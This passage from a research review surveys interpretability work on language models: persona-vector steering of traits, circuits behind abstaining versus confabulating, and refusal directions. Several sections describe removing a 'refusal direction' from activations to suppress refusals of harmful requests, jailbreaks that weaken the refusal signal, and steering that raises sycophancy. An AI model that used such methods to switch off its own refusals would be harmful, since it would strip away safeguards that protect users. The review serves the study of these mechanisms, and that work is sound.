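A trait is natural if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain is at most 10. It is steerable if it starts lower and gains more than 10. It is intractable if the model refuses to produce examples of the trait, which leaves nothing to build a vector from. Three invented traits show how this works:

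| Invented trait | Baseline | Score at strength 2.5 | Gain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidiness | 88 | 91 | 3 | Natural |
| Pomposity | 20 | 55 | 35 | Steerable |
| Spite | – | – | – | Intractable: the model refuses to write spiteful examples |

An intractable trait may still be present in the model, because a failure to extract a vector doesn't prove that the trait is absent.

### Which traits came out as defaults

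All nine agentic traits, including resourceful, collaborative and goal-oriented, were natural in both models. So were six of the eight teaching traits, such as patient and gentle. Playfulness was steerable in both models, and passion in Qwen. On 16 of 17 clinician traits, the models' defaults matched a psychologist's judgement of which traits are desirable.

The generic traits differed more between models. In Qwen, 16 were steerable and 3 were natural. In gpt-oss, 7 were steerable, 7 natural and 4 intractable, which leaves one of the 19 without a label. The models differ in size, developer and post-training, so the cause of the difference is unclear. gpt-oss-20b was also the judge, and it may have scored its own responses differently from Qwen's.

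Steering had the largest effects on exaggerated and undesirable styles. It raised hyperbole by 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss, impoliteness by 41 in Qwen, and sycophancy by 33 in gpt-oss. It lowered respectfulness in Qwen by about 2. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern on the Assistant Axis, with traits such as transparent and grounded towards the Assistant end and dramatic towards the other.

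Post-training probably explains some of this resistance to steering. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* measured the effect of four persona vectors on OLMo-3-7B after each stage of its post-training. Instruction fine-tuning weakened only the impoliteness vector. The evil and sycophancy vectors weakened after preference fine-tuning.

The labels also depend heavily on the questions. The researchers had 40 questions written to trigger each trait, and one of those for humour was "Tell me a joke". Humour was among gpt-oss's natural traits, but this may only mean that the model tells jokes when asked, rather than by default.

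The agentic questions have a related problem. One describes another agent that stopped working because its instructions were ambiguous, and asks how the model would proceed. A good answer describes resourceful behaviour, but a model that can describe it may still give up when using real tools. The nine natural labels are therefore evidence of how the models talk about agentic work, and much weaker evidence of how they do it. They are also not independent findings, because the traits overlap with one another and with general helpfulness.

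The match with the psychologist is reassuring, but it relies on one person's judgement. Most of the clinician traits are also fairly clearly good, such as empathy and owning up to mistakes, or bad, such as becoming too intimate with a patient and seeing disorders everywhere. A model trained to be helpful and careful would probably agree with most psychologists about these.

### Steering with two traits at once

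The researchers also steered Qwen towards two generic traits at the same time, testing all 171 pairs at layer 20 and full strength. A pair was constructive if both traits stayed high, dominant if one stayed high and the other was low, and destructive if both fell compared with steering towards each trait alone.

| Type of pair | Pairs | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive | Mean combined score (out of 200) |
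|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 171.5 |
| One natural, one steerable | 48 | 26 | 22 | 0 | 118.9 |
| Two steerable traits | 120 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 71.0 |

Each of the 40 destructive pairs consisted of two steerable traits. When a natural trait and a steerable one conflicted, the natural trait persisted. The researchers describe natural traits as anchors, which suggests that a default is harder to dislodge than a trait added by steering.

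The evidence for this is weaker than the total of 171 pairs might suggest. Qwen had only three natural generic traits, so the 51 pairs without a destructive result all include at least one of those three. One of the three traits was talkativeness, which is compatible with almost any other trait, since an angry or sarcastic answer can easily be long. Natural traits also have an advantage because they score highly before any steering, while a steerable trait depends on its vector still working when the researchers add a second one.

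Some destructive pairs may result from too much steering. Evil with sarcasm and evil with anger were destructive, although these traits hardly contradict each other. On average, the vectors in destructive pairs were more similar (cosine similarity 0.24) than those in constructive pairs (0.13). Adding similar vectors produces a larger total push, which may have damaged the responses. To test the anchor idea more directly, the researchers could have added only the steerable trait's vector and measured how much of the natural trait remained.

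### The ceiling on natural traits

Steering upwards can raise a trait with a baseline of 94 by at most 6 points, because the scale stops at 100. The trait therefore meets the condition for a small gain whatever effect its vector has. For traits with baselines above 90, the baseline alone determines the natural label.

Steering downwards gives more information. Feng and colleagues steered a model in both directions along ten personality vectors and found clear ceilings:

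| Trait | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |

Negative steering shows that the vectors for dependable and calm have large effects, which positive steering alone would not reveal. It also gives some evidence that a high default can depend on activity along the vector, although the size of the steering vector matters here, as it did for the Assistant Axis.

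A small gain can also mean that the vector is bad. In gpt-oss, steering towards humour lowered the humour score by 27 points on average, and steering towards empathy lowered empathy by 8. A ceiling can't explain such large drops. Either these vectors didn't represent the traits well or the steering damaged the responses. In both cases, the drop still counts as a gain of at most 10. The researchers acknowledge that they did not systematically try negative strengths, random vectors of the same length, or vectors built from shuffled labels. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* did run random and shuffled controls for its four traits.

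Averaging over layers can also put a vector below the cutoff even though it steers very well at one layer. For example, if its gains at five layers are 0, 0, 5, 40 and 0, the average is only 9, which is below the cutoff.

Some combinations of baseline and gain don't fit any class. Suppose formality has a baseline of 78 and rises to 95. Its gain of 17 is too large for a natural trait, and its baseline is too high for a steerable one. A trait that starts at 30 and gains only 4 doesn't fit either, as long as the researchers can build a vector for it. Optimism in gpt-oss was a real borderline case, with a baseline of 76.0 and a gain of 10.3, and the researchers counted it as steerable. They also counted four traits in Qwen and five in gpt-oss as natural, although a check using only the baseline put them below 70. The labels in these cases seem to have depended on the gain. Moving the gain cutoff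 to 5 or 15 changed up to ten labels per model, while moving the baseline cutoff to 65 or 75 changed none.

Even a vector with a large effect may not be specific to the trait it is named after. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on responses that contained hallucinations. They added the hallucination vector during training, which is supposed to stop the model from learning the trait, and removed it before testing. In Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, but the hallucination score was still 77.3%. The training data had made the model much more willing to comply with harmful requests, so the vector may have mainly prevented that damage. Each result comes from a single training run, but in all three models the hallucination vector affected refusal more than hallucination.

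A vector that steers a model toward a trait may not be the only one that can. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, the earliest vectors that steered the finished model had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining.

### What activations add to sampling responses

Both the baseline and the gain are scores that a judge gives to text. The researchers use the activations only to build a vector, which they then use to change the text. They don't measure where the model's ordinary activations fall along that vector. The label "natural" therefore mostly describes behaviour, and they could have obtained it by sampling responses and scoring them.

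The researchers tested this shortcut. They called a trait natural if its baseline was at least 70, intractable if the model refused to produce examples, and steerable otherwise. These labels matched those from the full procedure for 49 of 53 traits in Qwen and 46 of 52 in gpt-oss. Some agreement is inevitable, because the baseline is part of the definition. But the full procedure takes roughly 13 GPU-hours per trait, which is hard to justify for anyone who only wants to know the defaults.

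The full procedure adds an estimate of how easily someone could push the model away from its defaults, which is useful for finding risks. A model that is rarely sycophantic but becomes so with a small push may need more attention than one that is harder to push. The researchers also tried to predict steerability from the vectors themselves, and got a rank correlation of about 0.6 across 32 traits. This uses the activations more directly, but it predicts how the model responds to steering rather than how it behaves without it.

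Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, do measure the default's position along a vector. They collect activations under instructions to show a trait, to avoid it, and to be neutral. They then work out how far the neutral average lies from the "avoid" average towards the "show" average, and use this fraction, w, to estimate the neutral score:

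estimated score = s₋ + w(s₊ − s₋)

Here s₊ and s₋ are the judge's average scores for responses that show the trait and responses that avoid it. If s₊ is 95, s₋ is 15, and the neutral activations are 60% of the way from the avoiding activations to the showing ones, the estimate is 15 + 0.6 × 80 = 63.

The estimates vary much less with the choice of questions than direct scores do. For extraversion in Qwen2.5-7B, direct scores had a standard deviation of 15.3 across ten sets of questions, compared with 2.5 for the estimates. The average direct score was 58.8, so a set of questions one standard deviation above average would give extraversion a score of about 74, which is over the cutoff for a natural trait. The estimates averaged 42.9 and were all well below the cutoff.

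But the two averages differ by 16 points, and a stable estimate can still be wrong. For neuroticism in Llama-3-8B, the average direct score was 12.1 and the average estimate was 32.1. Since a default is what the model does, the direct average is right by definition if the questions are representative and the judge is reliable. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that neutral activations may not lie on the line between the two extremes, which would bias the estimate however many questions they used. Using ten sets of questions also makes direct scoring more stable, reducing the uncertainty in the extraversion average from 15.3 to about 4.8.

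A persona vector's accuracy may also depend on which character the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* extracted trait vectors while models played different personas, and found that the models represented the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently in each. The differences affected both steering and probes. A vector built in the default setting may therefore become less accurate as the model moves away from the Assistant persona, which is when a developer would most want to know what has changed.

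## Answering or admitting ignorance: two accounts of the default

Traits such as warmth show to some degree in almost every response, but other defaults matter only in particular situations, such as when a user asks something the model can't answer. The model can admit that it doesn't know, which researchers call abstaining, or it can make something up. Two lines of research have looked inside models to explain this choice, and they disagree about which behaviour is the default. In the first account, the model abstains unless something it recognises stops it. In the second, the model builds towards an answer from its early layers, and a later push towards abstaining is often too weak to change the outcome.

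### Declining by default in Claude

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku handles questions about people. They trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward blocks, made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a single prompt, they could then graph which features activate or inhibit others in producing the next token. Because the graph describes the replacement, they tested it by changing the same features in the original model.

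When Claude simply continued a piece of text, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball, which was a guess. When a user asked it which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him. The graph for the start of the apology has three main parts:

1. Features that are active in almost any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features.
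2. The name activates "unfamiliar name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" features further. A general feature for first names contributes to this, so the model seems to treat names as unfamiliar until it recognises them.
3. The "can't answer" features outweigh a parallel path that promotes naming a sport.

The first step is why this is called a default, because the conversation format alone helps activate the "can't answer" features. Anthropic described the result as counter-intuitive in its summary of the research.

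Claude answers the same question about Michael Jordan with "Basketball". Features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which in turn inhibit the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive on this prompt. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned them down on the Jordan prompt, Claude sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified".

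This mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact requested. Asked for one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Several "known answer" features were weakly active, and turning them down far enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, these features were inactive and Claude said it didn't know. Turning them up made it invent a paper. Lindsey and colleagues therefore leave open whether the mechanism detects what the model remembers or only estimates it from how familiar the name is.

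Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. These examples show that such a mechanism exists in Claude, but not how often it determines the outcome. Some interventions failed. For example, turning up the "unfamiliar name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make Claude decline. The interventions that did work needed strengths that were high compared with the features' normal activity, a concern that also applies to oversized steering vectors. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

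### Recognising names in a base model

A few months earlier, similar features had turned up in much smaller models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and dropped the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separate the two groups at the last token of the name:

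separation score = share of known entities on which the feature is active − share of unknown entities on which it is active

A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. For features that detect unknown entities, the score is the unknown share minus the known share. The researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types of entity, so a feature that worked for players but not for songs would rank poorly. The best features were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the nonexistent "Turquoise Submarine".

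The sparse autoencoders were trained on activations from the base model, which had not been trained to admit ignorance, but their features also affected the chat model. On 100 questions about unknown entities, steering Gemma 2 2B with the "unknown" feature raised its refusal rate to almost 100% for all four entity types. The same steering could also make the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. Steering with the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

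The steering vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream, so the near-100% result is weak evidence about normal operation. In a second, more convincing experiment, Ferrando and colleagues edited the model's weights so that no component could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply. The chat model evidently needs some activation along that direction to decline as often as it does. This suggests that post-training linked declining to a signal that pretraining had already produced, much as the Assistant persona seems to build on characters from pretraining.

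### The commit-abstain margin

Questions about made-up athletes are one kind of unanswerable question. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three other kinds, using ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from five families. The KUQ benchmark has questions with no established answer, such as unsolved research problems. SQuAD 2.0 has questions that an accompanying passage doesn't answer. MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, one of which is missing. All three datasets also contain answerable questions.

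The researchers measured each model's preference before it wrote anything. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and higher logits mean higher probabilities. They listed 17 tokens that typically begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a prompt x is:

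Δ(x) = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token

Suppose the best answering token is "Yes", with a logit of 18.00, and the best abstaining token is "I", with 14.75. The margin is 18.00 − 14.75 = 3.25, so "Yes" is e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as "I", and the model is very likely to answer. Qwen 3.5 4B had this margin on one unanswerable KUQ question. A negative margin means the model is more likely to abstain than to answer.

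The sign of the margin matched what the model did in its full response 97.6% of the time. Most of the exceptions began like an answer and then changed course. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811 over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. But it was above zero on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B. Nguyen and colleagues call these cases unsupported commitment, because the model answers even though its margin carries some information that the question is unanswerable.

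Some of the 27% may not be real failures. The paper gives two worked examples of replies it counts as unsupported commitment, and both are debatable. Llama 3.2 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. It replied that they could, which is a reasonable if overconfident answer. Ministral 3B was asked "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" about a passage that describes Labour's key figures losing their seats. It replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which arguably corrects the false premise.

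### Which components move the margin

Every attention head and feed-forward block adds to the residual stream, so the margin is approximately the sum of their contributions. In the multiple sclerosis example, the margin was +7.94. The feed-forward block at layer 19 contributed +8.27. The blocks at layers 21 and 27 pushed towards abstaining, contributing −2.29 and −2.73, but this was not enough to make the margin negative.

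To find out which components matter in general, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate between 0 (off) and 1 (fully on) and left the model's weights alone. They first adjusted the gates to minimise a loss:

loss = − average of (2y − 1) · Δ(x)

Here y is 1 for an answerable question and 0 for an unanswerable one, so minimising the loss raises the margin on answerable questions and lowers it on unanswerable ones. The optimisation was then continued twice, once with an added pressure to open every gate and once with an added pressure to close every gate. Irrelevant components follow the pressure. A component that stays open under pressure to close is labelled commitment-promoting, and one that stays closed under pressure to open is labelled abstention-promoting. The components that received the same label in at least eight of ten runs from different starting points make up the Commit-Abstain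 Circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components.

In all ten models, the components promoting commitment tended to be in earlier layers than those opposing it. On unanswerable questions, the summed contributions favoured answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, even when the model went on to abstain. The sum then fell sharply when the model abstained and rose further when it answered. This pattern is the basis for the claim that commitment builds early and a later correction often fails to reverse it. The order is much clearer in some models than in others, with an average gap in depth between the two kinds of component of 14% of the network in Llama 3.1 8B but only 2% in Gemma 3 4B.

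The label "abstention-promoting" can mislead, because it depends on how a component's effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. Nguyen and colleagues describe a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but it gets the abstention label because closing its gate helps on balance. A component that adds −2 on answerable questions and −1 on unanswerable ones would get the same label, although it promotes abstaining more strongly when the model should answer. We would not expect either pattern from a correction aimed at unanswerable questions.

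The interventions give mixed support to the labels. Moderately amplifying the abstention-promoting components reduced wrongly given answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, at the cost of more abstentions on answerable ones. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components had the opposite effect. Removing components gave messier results:

- Without the abstention-promoting components, 17.1% of all decisions switched from abstaining to answering and 7.8% switched the other way. But the average depends heavily on Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini. In four of the ten models, more decisions switched towards abstaining.
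- Without the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. Removing the parts that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more. It also damaged the margin's ability to separate the two kinds of question, much more than removing random components did.

The circuit clearly affects the decision, and the commitment-promoting components carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable. Early commitment followed by late correction plausibly describes the timing, but the evidence that particular components do the correcting is weaker.

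### Do the two accounts conflict?

"Default" means different things in the two accounts. Lindsey and colleagues use it for the state of the "can't answer" features when nothing inhibits them. This differs from the model's usual behaviour, since Claude 3.5 Haiku answers most ordinary questions. Nguyen and colleagues use it to describe the order in which contributions build up across layers, so a model could lean towards answering through most of its layers and still abstain most of the time.

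Neither answering nor abstaining is a default in the sense of what the models do most often. The ten models preferred to answer about 71% of the answerable questions and 27% of the unanswerable ones, which comes to 49% overall with equal numbers of each. Abstaining on answerable questions (about 29%) was therefore about as common as answering unanswerable ones. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 74% of the answerable MuSiQue questions.

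A simplified comparison shows where the accounts would actually disagree. Suppose one model declines unless it gets a strong signal of recognition, and another answers unless it gets a strong warning that the question is unanswerable:

| Question | Recognition | Warning | Declines by default | Answers by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-known fact about a famous person | Strong | Weak | Answers | Answers |
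| A fact about an unknown person | Weak | Strong | Declines | Declines |
| An obscure fact, with nothing suspicious in the question | Weak | Weak | Declines | Answers |
| An unanswerable question about something famous | Strong | Strong | Answers | Declines |

Lindsey and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues mostly used questions like those in the first two rows, which can't separate the accounts. Many of the questions in Nguyen and colleagues' benchmarks are closer to the last row, because they concern familiar subjects but lack an answer. The wrong answers there could come from a correction that is too weak or from recognition that misfires, as it did with Karpathy. The two mechanisms may also coexist. In Llama 3.1 8B, one line of research found entity features that affect refusals, and the other found contributions towards answering that build up early.

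The third row is the most informative. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) included 153 obscure questions about events from before the models' training data ended, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B attempted all of them and got 102 wrong. It refused 147 of the 784 questions in the whole set, and all 147 were about later events. This model therefore seems to answer by default, with a recent date serving as the warning that makes it refuse.

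Kazei concludes that the default in Qwen3-1.7B is the reverse of the one reported for Claude and Gemma 2, and that post-training probably determines which default a model has. Behaviour on recent events supports this. Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B answered almost the same share of all questions correctly, 30% to 32%. But when they didn't correctly answer a question about a recent event, Llama refused 97.5% of the time and Qwen about a third of the time, with Gemma in between. Meta's description of Llama 3 includes a training stage that teaches the model to refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong, and the Qwen3 and Gemma reports don't mention an equivalent. The models differ in other ways too, so a proper test would train copies of the same base model with and without such a stage. Claude's guess of pickleball also fits this explanation, because Claude declined to name a sport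 for Batkin only when it was acting as the assistant.

### Detecting an unanswerable question without abstaining

If post-training determines when a model abstains, its activations could accurately encode whether a question is answerable without this information having much effect on what the model does. Llama 3.1 8B seems to be an extreme case. On the SelfAware benchmark, a linear probe at layer 15 distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind) of 97.4%, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions.

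The model also abstained on 641 of 2,337 answerable questions, or 27.4%. It was slightly more likely to abstain on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, although a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly from its activations. On average, the unanswerable questions it answered were further along the "unanswerable" direction than those on which it abstained. We would expect the opposite if the model relied on this direction to decide when to abstain.

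These results don't establish that the model represents a question as unanswerable and answers it anyway. SelfAware's answerable questions come from existing quiz and research datasets, while its unanswerable ones were collected separately, and many of those are hypothetical, subjective or about the future. The wording alone may be enough to identify them, so the probe's score should be compared with how well the text alone predicts answerability. Some of the questions also invite an opinion, so answering them isn't always a mistake. On Nguyen and colleagues' benchmarks, the same model preferred to abstain on 65% of the unanswerable KUQ questions and 98% of those in MuSiQue, so its abstention rate depends heavily on the questions.

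Nguyen and colleagues found a smaller gap, using the contributions of individual components instead of a whole layer's activations. A small network trained on the circuit's contributions correctly decided whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. It abstained on 12.7% of answerable questions, compared with 32.0% for the sign. A linear classifier achieved most of the gain in accuracy. Some of the information in the separate contributions is evidently lost when the model adds them up. The network was right on 92% of KUQ questions but only 75% to 77% on the other two benchmarks, where answerable and unanswerable questions look more alike. The comparison included no method that used only the text.

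Kazei did make this comparison for the related problem of predicting whether a model will refuse or give a wrong answer. He trained classifiers on the words of the question and on its topic, length and expected difficulty. In Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, a probe on the activations beat the best of these by 7.4 and 16.3 percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B the advantage was only 2.2 points, which is within the noise, though it was 18 to 25 points on two other sets of trivia questions. The activations therefore contain information about the coming decision that these text classifiers miss. Predicting whether an answer would be correct was harder. In Qwen, the probe added 3 points or less to the text classifiers on Kazei's own questions.

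### One direction for abstaining or several

A developer who wants a model to admit ignorance more often might steer it along a direction in its activations. Kazei found three directions in Qwen3-1.7B that could each make the model begin a refusal on questions it had previously got wrong. One came from a probe, one from a sparse autoencoder and one from directly optimising for the opening words of a refusal, and they were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Steering along the probe's direction, with a push of 0.9 times the length of the residual stream, produced such openings 97% of the time.

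Only 30% of these responses ended up as refusals. The model would begin with words like "As of 2024" and then give an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at about the same rate, so the directions seem to control little beyond the first word. This also limits what we can infer from the commit-abstain margin. The first token predicts very well what an unmodified model will do, but forcing a different first token often doesn't change the outcome. Pushing in the opposite direction was more effective, turning 77% of refusals into wrong answers while leaving 93% of correct answers intact.

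The reason for abstaining may also matter. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) computed separate directions for ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, mainly in Qwen3-4B. Each direction came from 64 pairs of prompts that differ as little as possible. In a pair for missing knowledge, one prompt asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the other who wrote a novel that doesn't exist. Such pairs avoid much of the problem with SelfAware, where the two kinds of question come from different sources. Directions from these pairs also had larger steering effects than directions from unrelated sets of prompts.

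The cosine similarities between the three directions were between 0.09 and 0.19, or angles of about 79 to 85 degrees. This overlap is small, but larger than the 0.02 or so typical of random directions in this model. Because of the overlap, subtracting the direction for harmful requests also led the model to invent an actress for a film character, when its earlier answer had been that it couldn't remember the character. Itai and colleagues found that the directions for missing knowledge and harmful requests each affected all three kinds of abstention, while the direction for ambiguity affected missing knowledge but not harmful requests. They tested the directions only on prompts built like those that produced them, so the effects may not carry over to ordinary questions.

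Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, focus more on what the two kinds of refusal share. They used 213 sets of four matched prompts and found that both kinds share a refusal direction and differ mainly in the upper layers. They propose that the model first selects refusal, and that later layers determine whether the reason is ignorance or safety. Safety signals carried over to knowledge refusals better than knowledge signals did to safety refusals.

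Angles of around 80 degrees are hard to reconcile with a shared direction, but the two groups used different models and prompts. Itai and colleagues also contrasted prompts on which a model should abstain with prompts it should answer, regardless of what it did. Their three directions may therefore mostly represent the reasons for abstaining, such as an unfamiliar name, and share a smaller component that represents the decision to abstain. Comparing cases where the model abstained with cases where it had the same reason to abstain but answered would separate the decision from the reason.

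## Refusing and agreeing: whether the direction that steers is the one the model uses

A model that refuses a dangerous request may be responding to the harm the request could do, or only to features that its training linked with refusing. Researchers can steer models into and out of refusing fairly easily, but this doesn't show that a model relies on the steering direction when it isn't being steered. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu tested this for refusal and sycophancy in the same model and got different results for the two.

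### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 openly available chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that they could remove from the activations to suppress refusals of harmful requests, or add to make the model refuse harmless ones. When they added the direction while asking a Gemma model for three benefits of yoga, the model declined, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

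Arditi and colleagues named it the refusal direction because of its effects, but acknowledged that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Their comparison couldn't settle this because the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. A direction that separates the two groups could therefore represent either a property of the request or what the model is about to do.

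### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, and these mistakes make it possible to separate the two explanations. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at activations at two points. At the end of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered resembled those for other harmful requests. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that follows the request, they resembled those for other requests that the model answered. The activations therefore seem to reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and, just before the reply, whether the model will answer or refuse.

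This gives one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one makes a model refuse harmless requests, so that test can't distinguish them. The researchers instead asked models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, the normal answer for baking a cake is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes it to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For making a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes it to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should not change the answer that way.

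A commenter on the researchers' online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly producing words associated with refusal. Kazei's experiments on made-up answers also suggest this, since steering often made the model begin a refusal without going on to refuse.

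Separating harmfulness from refusal also helps explain some jailbreaks, which lower the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. A strong harmfulness signal therefore does not guarantee refusal. In Qwen2, a detector based on the harmfulness signal was 75% accurate on jailbreaks that use persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe content.

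### Different kinds of refusal

Models also decline harmless requests, such as those that leave out essential information, need an ability the model lacks, or assume that the model has a body. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly at right angles. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

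Some of this similarity may come from the method. For ten of the eleven kinds, the researchers subtracted the average activation on the same pool of harmless prompts, so those directions share a component. Sparse autoencoders provided more specific evidence of a common core, a small set of features that was active across all the kinds of refusal. Many other features, such as those for legal disclaimers, were active in only one or a few kinds.

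Steering with any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. At the strengths chosen for Gemma, adding any of them made it refuse 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. Any two directions would look alike at such extremes, but Joad and colleagues found a similar trade-off at lower strengths. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model refuse. The direction for requests that treat the model as human made it stress that it wasn't human, while the direction for incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

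Removing a direction was more informative. Without the direction for safety refusals, models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or impossible requests.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, also found that whether a single direction can control refusal depends on why the model refuses. In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, one direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training. But when the model was instructed to refuse everything, including harmless questions about physics, even five directions at once couldn't reliably control its refusals.

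The wording of a refusal can change while the decision stays the same. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) used ten questions that Gemma-2-9B already declined to answer, all about its own instructions. Adding the direction for harmful requests to the model's activations raised the rate of safety phrases such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions of the same length. The model still refused more than 80% of the time.

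The opposite experiment had a weaker effect. When the researchers added the direction for questions about the model to harmful requests, phrases such as "as an AI" rose only from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. They conclude that the direction for harmful requests carries information about both the type of request and the vocabulary of the refusal. They tested only ten prompts per condition. Their list of safety phrases also includes "I cannot provide", so part of the increase in those phrases may just be more formulaic refusals. Son and colleagues found a related effect when they compared safety refusals with admissions of ignorance. Steering along each type's direction also changed the reason the model gave.

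### What the refusal signal depends on

A developer might hope that a model refuses a harmful request because of its broader understanding of right and wrong. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested this in OLMo-3-7B with 42 pairs of matched requests that led to opposite moral judgements. The experiment swapped activations between the two requests in a pair and measured how far this moved the model along a refusal direction and along a direction for moral judgement. It then swapped only the part of the activations that lies along directions for moral content:

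transfer = shift from swapping only the moral directions ÷ shift from swapping everything

With 3 moral directions, the transfer was 0.46 for judgement and 0.27 for refusal. With 16, it rose to 0.66 for judgement but was 0.24 for refusal. A single direction for harm gave 0.33 for refusal, so the wider moral content seems to add little. About three-quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model responds to a fairly narrow harm signal.

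This conclusion is tentative because the confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal includes zero, and because OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a separate test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the transfer was about the same for refusal (0.85) as for judgement (0.79), which suggests that its refusals do draw on broad moral content. Qwen2.5-7B fell between OLMo-3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

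The refusal direction also seems to come largely from post-training. In OLMo-3, it had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest equivalent in the base model, compared with 0.757 for the moral directions. By contrast, Gemma 2's signal for unfamiliar names already existed in the base model, and post-training then linked it to declining to answer.

### Why successful steering isn't enough

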